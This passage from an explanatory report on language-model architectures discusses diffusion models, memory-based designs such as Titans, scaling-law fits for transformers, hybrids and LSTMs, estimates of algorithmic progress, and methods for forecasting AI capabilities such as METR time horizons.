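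Part of the gap comes from Google's choices. A second stage of training combined reinforcement learning with practice at finishing in fewer passes. This raised the model's output from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass and its average score on two hard tests by ten points, but it also shortened its answers by almost half. DiffusionGemma writes about 4,000 tokens per problem, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4, so it loses some of the benefit of longer reasoning. In rare cases it also gets stuck repeating a word.

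Mercury 2's scores suggest that diffusion models can perform better than DiffusionGemma, although nobody outside the company knows how much larger Mercury is or how it was made. Diffusion also did well in an earlier comparison at equal size, where LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's autoregressive LLaMA 3 8B, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

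The speed advantage depends on having idle circuits. Each pass computes 256 positions to produce about 20 tokens, or 13 positions per token, where an ordinary model computes one. A busy server already keeps its circuits occupied by handling many users at once, so the extra arithmetic reduces its total output. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous users, although the team had not yet optimised its software for large batches. Google's launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), therefore recommends the model for local use and warns that it can cost more to serve in the cloud. It also recommends Gemma 4 for anyone who needs the best quality.

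### The cost of training from scratch

Google's shortcut avoids the largest known drawback of diffusion, which is the extra compute needed for training. A 2025 study estimated that a diffusion model needs 16 times the training compute of a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check that figure. The table shows how the multiple for diffusion models trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs changed as they updated the method.

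| Diffusion model | Training compute relative to a left-to-right model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older way of scoring | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate layers for finished and noisy text | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, with separate layers | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, with separate layers | 3.0 |

The first reduction comes purely from a change in measurement. The older method scored a model as if it filled in tokens in a random order, but in use the model starts with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. The later reductions are real, but they come largely from making the diffusion model more like a left-to-right model. With blocks of one token, it would write from left to right. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. DiffusionGemma's blocks of 256 tokens are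 eight times as long as the longest in the study, so a similar model trained from scratch would probably be nearer the top of the table.

Researchers disagree about which kind of noise is best. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that random tokens, the kind DiffusionGemma uses, become the better choice as compute grows, and suggested that such models might eventually outscale left-to-right training. The paper derived its scaling laws from models with at most 570 million parameters, then used models with up to 10 billion to confirm the trend. But a 2026 study that Wang and colleagues cite put the compute multiple for random tokens at 23, which is worse than for masks.

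### Learning more from the same text

Diffusion models look better than left-to-right models when text is scarcer than compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 200 models on 25 million to 100 million different tokens, repeating the same text up to 800 times. Left-to-right models were ahead at first. With 100 million tokens, however, they did best after about 50 repetitions and then began to memorise the text, while diffusion models were still improving at 500.

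Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same crossover with larger datasets in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. A diffusion model with a billion parameters learned about as much from 0.5 billion different tokens as a left-to-right model did from 1.5 billion. They also trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code repeated about 150 times, and the diffusion model performed better. One explanation is that there are 2ᴸ ways to mask a text of L tokens, so the diffusion model seldom sees the same masked version twice, whereas a left-to-right model sees the same L beginnings every time.

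If variety is the reason, an ordinary model should benefit from it too. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, using models of about 0.6 billion parameters trained for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. The plain left-to-right model averaged 46.8 on six tests, and the diffusion model averaged 48.1. A left-to-right model with dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the activity in the feed-forward blocks during training, scored 51.3. Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, gave 50.0.

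Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a similar benefit by adding this kind of noise to a left-to-right model's input. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the model's best loss from 4.015 to 3.841, and a mixture of such techniques lowered it to 3.805. The model had only 150 million parameters.

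Ni and colleagues had also tried noise and dropout, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Neither result is decisive, because the two groups used different data and model sizes, and Gao and colleagues' main comparison ran the diffusion model only with the standard settings. But a developer who is short of text can try dropout with very little effort before giving up left-to-right training, which weakens the case for switching.

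### Where diffusion fits

Diffusion suits tasks in which later text constrains earlier text, such as filling a gap in a document or editing code. It also suits predictable output. When DiffusionGemma extracted data into a fixed format or copied out a program with a bug corrected, it finished blocks in two or three passes. Google also fine-tuned the model on Sudoku, where every cell constrains others in both directions, and accuracy rose from zero to 84% while the number of passes fell from 41 to 11. These results show how much the training helped, but not how Gemma 4 would do after the same training.

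Parallel writing helps less with long reasoning, because each step often needs the result of the one before. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Collatz sequence, in which a simple rule turns each number into the next. The model could not predict more than one number ahead, so parallel writing has little benefit on that task.

This helps explain why the leading open models of 2026 still generate text from left to right. Their developers serve many users at once, which removes most of the speed advantage of diffusion models. To switch, they would also have to pay several times as much for training or accept the losses from converting an existing model. Chen and colleagues add that diffusion models handle answers of varying length awkwardly and that the software for them is immature.

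### Memory that learns while the model runs

Other proposals change the network itself. The closest to current practice is Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024. It builds on a property of the linear recurrent layers described earlier. Their state S should return the value v when given the key k, so one can treat the error, ½‖Sk − v‖², as a small training loss. One step of gradient descent on it gives

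Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − β(Sₜ₋₁k − v)kᵀ

which is exactly DeltaNet's update. In this sense, DeltaNet already learns while it reads. Titans replaces the matrix S with a small neural network and updates that network's weights at every step in the same way. A token that the memory predicts badly causes a larger change, and old content gradually fades. The other weights stay fixed, and the main versions keep attention for nearby text.

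The Google team tested Titans with up to 760 million parameters and reported accurate retrieval from texts of more than two million tokens. The team's successor models, Atlas and Hope, reached 1.3 billion parameters in 2025. Independent evidence is scarcer and more mixed. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt Titans for *Titans Revisited* (2025) because Google had not released the code. In their small experiments, adding the memory improved results over attention alone, but the complete model did not always beat established alternatives.

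### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Pathway, describes a more radical-sounding design: a network of artificial neurons that interact only with their neighbours, as in a brain. The network stores short-term memory in the strengths of its connections. When one neuron's activity precedes another's, the connection between them grows by the product of the two activities, a rule that neuroscientists call Hebbian learning.

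The version that runs on GPUs is more conventional. It adds up products of activities, as a linear recurrent layer does to store values under keys, and Pathway's researchers classify the design as an attention-based state-space model. They report that it rivals transformers built like GPT-2 on language and translation, given equal data and between 10 million and a billion parameters. Because GPT-2 is an old model, this result is weak evidence of how the design would compare with a modern transformer.

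Pathway has since turned to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. In Lorica's interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discussed the results of a model with 150 million parameters and claims of much lower running costs. Pathway's *BDH-CQ* (2026) cites a black-box evaluation on the first version of ARC-AGI and a related test. Such an evaluation can confirm that a system gets the answers right, but it can't show whether the architecture is the reason or whether the design would work as a general language model.

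### Neural operators

Neural operators predict how physical quantities change over space and time, so they don't compete with language models. Their input is a whole field, such as the temperature at every point of a chip, and their output is another, such as the temperature a second later. In the common Fourier version, each layer splits the field into waves, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights, and adds everything up again. Because the weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can work on a coarser or finer grid.

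Accelerated Understanding, a start-up founded by the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, claims that its model accepts 5 trillion units of data in one prompt. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, repeats the company's claim that this is about 5 million times as much as the flagship models of Anthropic and Google accept. If a unit is one value on a grid, 5 trillion would fill a cube with about 17,000 points along each side. That would be a very large simulation, but a grid value isn't comparable to a token, and the input's size isn't evidence that the predictions are accurate.

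The technique is better supported than the company's claim. Anandkumar's earlier research group reported weather forecasts as accurate as those from conventional methods, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has published experimental forecasts from FourCastNet, a model based on neural operators.

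## Do scaling laws change when the architecture changes?

Developers can't afford to train a large model in every design they might adopt, so they train small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to predict the loss of a much more expensive model. Switching between modern designs seems to change a scaling law's coefficients but leave its exponents roughly the same. The earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers probably changed an exponent, and switching to mixtures of experts may do so too.

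### Coefficients and exponents

Most studies use the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

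Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, this gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, and lowers the loss to 2.49.

Suppose a new architecture lowers B from 94.9 to 83.7 and leaves everything else unchanged, including a β of 0.22. It then cuts the tokens needed to reach any given loss by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.77, however large the training run is. If a design instead matches the old one at a billion tokens but has a β of 0.24, it saves nothing at that size and more as training runs grow.

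| Tokens the new design uses | Saving from the lower B | Saving from the higher β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.77× | 1.00× |
| 10 billion | 1.77× | 1.23× |
| 100 billion | 1.77× | 1.52× |
| 1 trillion | 1.77× | 1.87× |
| 10 trillion | 1.77× | 2.31× |

The design with the lower B would perform better in a trial with 10 billion tokens, although the other design is better at a trillion. Exponents therefore matter most for forecasting, and they are the hardest part of the formula to measure.

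### The fits for Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues fitted this formula to transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet networks and hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer. They trained each architecture in seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, on the same data and with the same settings. They measured every model at five points between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements per architecture. They averaged the loss over 11 collections of text.

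They fitted the formula once with all five numbers free and once with both exponents fixed at 0.22.

| Fit | Architecture | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Transformer | 1.65 | 108.8 | 0.25 | 83.5 | 0.21 |
| Free | Hybrid | 1.60 | 71.1 | 0.23 | 81.7 | 0.22 |
| Fixed exponents | Transformer | 1.55 | 66.6 | 0.22 | 94.9 | 0.22 |
| Fixed exponents | Hybrid | 1.58 | 65.1 | 0.22 | 83.7 | 0.22 |

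In the free fit, the exponents are statistically indistinguishable. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.15 to 0.30 for the transformer and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the hybrid. Fixing the exponents narrows the other intervals enough to show a clear difference in B, the basis for the claim that hybrids learn more from each token. If B were the only difference, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid.

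Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's saving in text is 1.3 times at a billion parameters, rising to 1.9 times at 70 billion. These projections come from the free fit, where the two values of B are almost equal, so they depend largely on the exponents, which the data barely determine. At 7 billion parameters the projected saving is 1.68 times, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.47, so the hybrid might need more text than the transformer. The same calculation with the fixed-exponent numbers gives about 1.3 times at a billion parameters and 1.5 times at 70 billion. Both are below 1.8 because the hybrid's fitted E is slightly higher.

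The projections also involve much shorter training runs than developers use for large models. They estimate how many tokens each design needs to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small experiments. A transformer with 70 billion parameters would need 9 billion tokens and a hybrid 4.8 billion, whereas developers train models of that size on trillions.

Predicting the loss of real models is a better test of the fits. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the predictions were off by 0.28%. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the formula predicted 2.05 and the real loss was 2.02, an error of 1.69%. These predictions are impressive for a formula fitted to models with at most a billion parameters. But E makes up most of the loss, so errors given as percentages of the total loss make the fit look better than it is. The error at 32 billion parameters is about as large as the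 difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models, which had losses of 2.17 and 2.14.

The fixed-exponent fit predicts that difference less well. Given the sizes and token counts of the two real runs, it predicts nearly the same loss for both, about 2.15 to 2.16, because at trillions of tokens the term with B is small and the hybrid's higher E cancels its advantage. The real hybrid had a lower loss, but it also had a somewhat better data mix. The evidence for a hybrid advantage is therefore strongest near the scale of the experiments. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the free fit puts the hybrid's loss 0.04 to 0.10 below the transformer's, but at 10²² FLOPs the interval for the difference includes zero.

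Merrill and colleagues explain why B might change without the exponents by adapting a theory from Eric Michaud and colleagues. Suppose that predicting text draws on many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1). If a model needs T examples to learn a skill, then after D tokens it has learned roughly the n most common ones, where n^(a+1) is proportional to D/T. The rarer skills account for the remaining loss:

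remaining loss ∝ n^−a ∝ (D/T)^(−a/(a+1))

Halving the number of examples an architecture needs to learn has the same effect as doubling the text. This lowers B, but the exponent stays the same because it depends only on a, which describes the text. The theory treats skills as all-or-nothing and leaves out how training proceeds, so Merrill and colleagues advise against relying on its exact numbers.

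### Other fits for hybrids

A scaling law fitted early in training can exaggerate the differences between architectures. Qiao and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to a perplexity-based measure of how well a model handles long documents. They trained seven designs for up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and by the end the designs did about equally well on this measure. If they had stopped at 100, they would have found much larger differences.

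*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) raises a similar possibility for ordinary loss. In its fits of loss against the amount of training data, the transformer and the hybrids approached nearly the same minimum, about 1.82, so given unlimited text, the transformer would eventually catch up. But in its fits against compute, the minimum was 0.64 for the transformer and 0.58 for SambaY, the paper's own hybrid. These minima are extrapolated far beyond the data, so small differences between them are weak evidence about which design would eventually reach the lower loss.

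The architecture also affects how a developer should divide compute between model size and training text. Bae and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters at five compute budgets. Transformers did best with about 20 tokens per parameter, Mamba did best with larger models and less text, and hybrids fell in between. The free fits from Merrill and colleagues also favor larger models and less text for hybrids than for transformers. For 10²² FLOPs, they predict that the best transformer would have 13.5 billion parameters and train on 124 billion tokens, while the best hybrid would have 21.6 billion parameters and train on 77 billion tokens. A developer who applies the transformer's proportions to a hybrid may therefore underestimate how well the hybrid can perform.

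### From LSTMs to transformers

Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results on whether architecture affects scaling exponents. Joel Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that it had little effect, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues reported much the same for translation in 2022. But in 2021 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that, in modelling speech, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

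The question affects how researchers measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in architecture and training methods. They usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this gain from 231 published models, using a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending such a trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of a factor of about 22,000.

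Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data, and they warn that an improvement may be worth more at one scale than at another. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a statistical objection. If developers give more compute to models with better algorithms, and the dataset doesn't record everything that makes those algorithms better, the method can't correctly separate the effect of compute from the effect of algorithms.

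*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. The researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older ones. Most changes mattered little. For example, the modern method of marking positions by rotation improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function improved it by 1.17. Altogether, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

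Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted the rest to training compute C:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^−0.067

At equal loss, the transformer's compute grows only as the 0.72 power of the LSTM's. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold, since it grows as the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

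Reverting four components of the transformer to older versions lowered its scaling exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as practically no change, but over a millionfold increase in compute it would add up to a factor of about 1.8 in compute efficiency.

The other gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended increasing size and text in equal proportion. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, that model would reach a loss of 2.22, and a better-balanced model would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. The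 reduction would be greater for larger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the 2023 budget. Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add up, and we can use them to measure how much each change contributed.

| Change | Gain | log₁₀ of the gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
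| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents might explain the difference.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters in the transformers and 20.5 million in the LSTMs. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation to 2023 spans a factor of about 65,000 in compute. The estimated total gain is 3,360, but varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, gives values from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most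 of the gain throughout that range.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, which had a single layer at every size, while the transformers grew deeper as they grew wider. A two-layer LSTM did worse, but researchers have spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for transformers. During training, the learning signal in the LSTM could travel back only 32 tokens. The texts were just 128 tokens long, which may have hurt the transformers, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that transformers gain most on tokens later in a long text.

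Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a theoretical reason for caution. They argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents for the whole family of current language models:

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here m is the model's width and ℓ its number of layers. The data term shrinks slowly because the softmax's training signals get smaller as predictions become more confident. The width term comes from interference when a model stores more concepts than its vectors have entries. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. A model's parameter count N is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so when width and depth are well proportioned, their two terms together shrink as N^(−1/3). Architecture and data then affect only the coefficients. Liu and Gore expect this to hold also for mixtures of experts and looped transformers,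 unless these designs alter the underlying mechanisms.

They also suggest that the data exponent is smaller and depends more on the text early in training, when the model's predictions are still vague. The models that Gundlach and colleagues compared had losses between 4.4 and 5.3, far above the large Olmo models' losses of about 2, so an exponent measured on them might not hold at lower losses. The formula also suggests that a one-layer network would stop improving sooner than one that grows deeper, though Liu and Gore derived the depth term for transformers rather than LSTMs.

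They checked their theory on only three families of transformers, two of which varied enough in shape to test width and depth separately. For the Olmo transformer, Merrill and colleagues estimated a data exponent of 0.21, and the upper end of the interval, 0.30, is below the one third that the theory predicts.

Given the experiments on speech and text, it seems likely that LSTMs and transformers have different scaling exponents, but the factor of 352 is little more than a rough guess. The gap probably isn't due to recurrence in general, because the Gated DeltaNet networks with no attention layers in the Olmo experiments had exponents statistically indistinguishable from the transformer's.

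### Why measured progress depends on the baseline

When efficiency gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with compute that grows about 4.1-fold a year, in line with the historical trend. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year, because the gap widens with compute. The mixture-of-experts model's efficiency advantage over a dense transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison annual progress is zero.

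The estimate of 22,000, measured against old models, may therefore reflect growing budgets as much as new ideas, and the trend could slow if budgets stopped growing. The trend also applies mainly to developers who can afford large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain at only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A small laboratory might reject a promising architecture because its advantage appears only at a scale the laboratory can't reach.

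The analysis stops in 2023 and covers only the compute for initial training, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Mixtures of experts

The constant factor of two for mixtures of experts is the weakest part of that example. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier publications, and more recent fits suggest that the advantage grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) measures how much more compute a dense model needs to match a mixture of experts. Its formula predicts a factor of more than seven at 10²² FLOPs for a model that activates 3.1% of its parameters and divides them among many small experts. The researchers fitted the formula to models with a factor below six, and it accurately predicted the factors of models above six. A gain that grows as a power of compute changes an exponent in the scaling law. If the trend continues,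 a developer who adopts more experts does make progress even relative to dense transformers.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula with terms for sparsity S, which is higher when each token uses a smaller part of the model:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)

N is now the total number of parameters. With N fixed, a sparser model does less computation per token and has a higher loss. But the same compute can then train a larger model or cover more text. On balance, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at all five compute budgets, up to the highest sparsity tested, 0.981. For a dense model, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Developers can therefore still use a scaling law after they add experts, but they have to fit the effect of sparsity as well as size and data.

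In theory, changing the architecture could change either the constants or the exponents in a scaling law. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged.

Forecasters also can't just multiply the savings from separate studies. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the individual gains over an LSTM gave 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. Bae and colleagues' results suggest something similar for hybrids and mixtures of experts, which developers now often combine. With a billion active parameters and equal amounts of training text, their hybrid with alternating layers had a loss 0.015 lower than the transformer's. Adding experts to both models lowered each one's loss by more than 0.08 but reduced the difference between them to 0.003,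 although the hybrid still needed 18% less training compute.

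## Can capabilities be forecast across a change of architecture?

Scaling laws predict loss, but most people who want a forecast care about what a model will be able to do. Their questions may differ considerably, and the usual method for answering each one relies on a different assumption about architecture.

| Question | Usual method | Assumption about architecture |
|---|---|---|
| How well will this design do at a larger scale? | Fit curves to small models of the same design | The design stays the same |
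| How capable will the best models be in a year or two? | Extend a trend across many developers' models | New designs keep adding about as much as they have so far |
| When will a new design take over? | Expert judgement or betting | The change of design is itself the prediction |

Forecasts of when a new architecture will become dominant have the least data behind them. Language modelling has had only one complete replacement, when transformers displaced recurrent networks, and the time from invention to wide use varies a lot. Other developers adopted DeepSeek's latent attention within about two years, whereas looped layers date from 2018 and the press did not report them in an OpenAI flagship model until 2026. Forecasts of task scores and of overall progress in the field are easier to check against results.

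### From loss to task scores

A developer can predict a model's task score in two steps, first predicting its loss on the correct answers from its size and training data, then converting that loss into accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The curves for both steps were fitted to small models that took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

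Such success isn't typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely alter the trend.

Loss is an imperfect guide to capabilities because it averages over every token, and most tokens don't test any given ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is a name that the model can get right only by retrieving it from far back in the text. If a new kind of layer raises the name's probability from 1% to 99%, the loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by less than 0.005. The difference in loss between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid was 0.03, so a comparison of losses could easily miss a large gain in recall.

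This matters most when the architecture changes, because a new design can alter which tokens a model predicts well. For example, doubling β changed the Olmo hybrids' state tracking but barely affected their loss, and Saunshi's looped transformer beat a standard one at word problems despite its higher perplexity. Post-training can widen such gaps between loss and capability, as Olmo Hybrid's low AIME score afterward showed. So a developer who has fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on transformers can't assume it holds for a hybrid or looped model.

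### Sudden gains and how researchers measure them

Scores on some tasks stay near zero as models grow and then rise steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, forecasts would be unreliable even without a change of architecture.

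Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement on individual tokens appears as a sudden jump in the test score.

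| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Probability of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

In the tests that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. Many of the jumps became smooth curves when the scores gave partial credit.

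The jumps still matter despite this reply. Someone who wants working code or a correct proof needs the whole answer, so the leap from 1% to 82% is real for that user. The argument does offer forecasters a better quantity to extrapolate, provided they can find one before the jump happens. But smoother scoring can't predict what a missing component would add. In a small experiment in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a recurrent network with a state of 64 numbers failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer of full attention cut the error to zero, though the layer also added memory, so the two networks didn't have equal resources. Testing larger and larger networks without attention would not have revealed that gain in advance.

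Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no scale for AI capability on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale, we can't say that a model was a big leap. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a ten-point change may represent very different amounts of improvement depending on the starting score.

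### Trends across many models

Trend forecasts avoid the details of any one design. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and test models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes:

P(success) = σ(b (log h − log t))

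Here σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero, and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is called its 50% time horizon.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

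| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× | ryan_greenblatt |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× | Kinniment and colleagues |

METR changed its set of tasks over this period, so part of the difference between rows may come from the tasks. The trend has still been useful. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls forecasting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a newer set of tasks.

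*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most careful test of whether such lines have bent. It covers METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, an index from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's own measure, which puts models on a common scale. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve on each series, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions, mainly for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

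Progress had sped up in three of the four series. The best fit across them was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much.

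No one has traced a comparable break to an architecture, but a test like this would probably miss one. Epoch AI could sort models into reasoning and non-reasoning because developers advertise the difference, but the designs of the leading closed models are secret, so outsiders can't sort them by architecture. Mixtures of experts and more efficient forms of attention also spread over several years, and such gradual gains would add to the slope of the trend without causing a break in it.

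Even so, reasoning training probably mattered more than architecture for the break in 2024. Developers can apply it to a model they have already trained, whereas a new architecture usually needs a new training run. It also teaches a model to write out intermediate results, which gives a standard transformer extra sequential steps. By contrast, most changes to attention since 2017 were meant to save memory or computation. They may have helped indirectly, since a smaller KV cache reduces the memory needed for long reasoning.

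Epoch AI can't isolate the effect of reasoning training either, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, using more computation per answer and having models write reasoning tokens at about the same time. More reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a leap, as ryan_greenblatt noted in August 2025. It had seemed plausible that scaling it up would bring eight-hour horizons by then, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

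The kind of task also matters. In WeirdML, the one series that did not speed up, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The series that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in several other tests of software, mathematics and science, but these too have checkable answers. In METR's newer tasks that call for judgement, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

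### What the trend lines leave out

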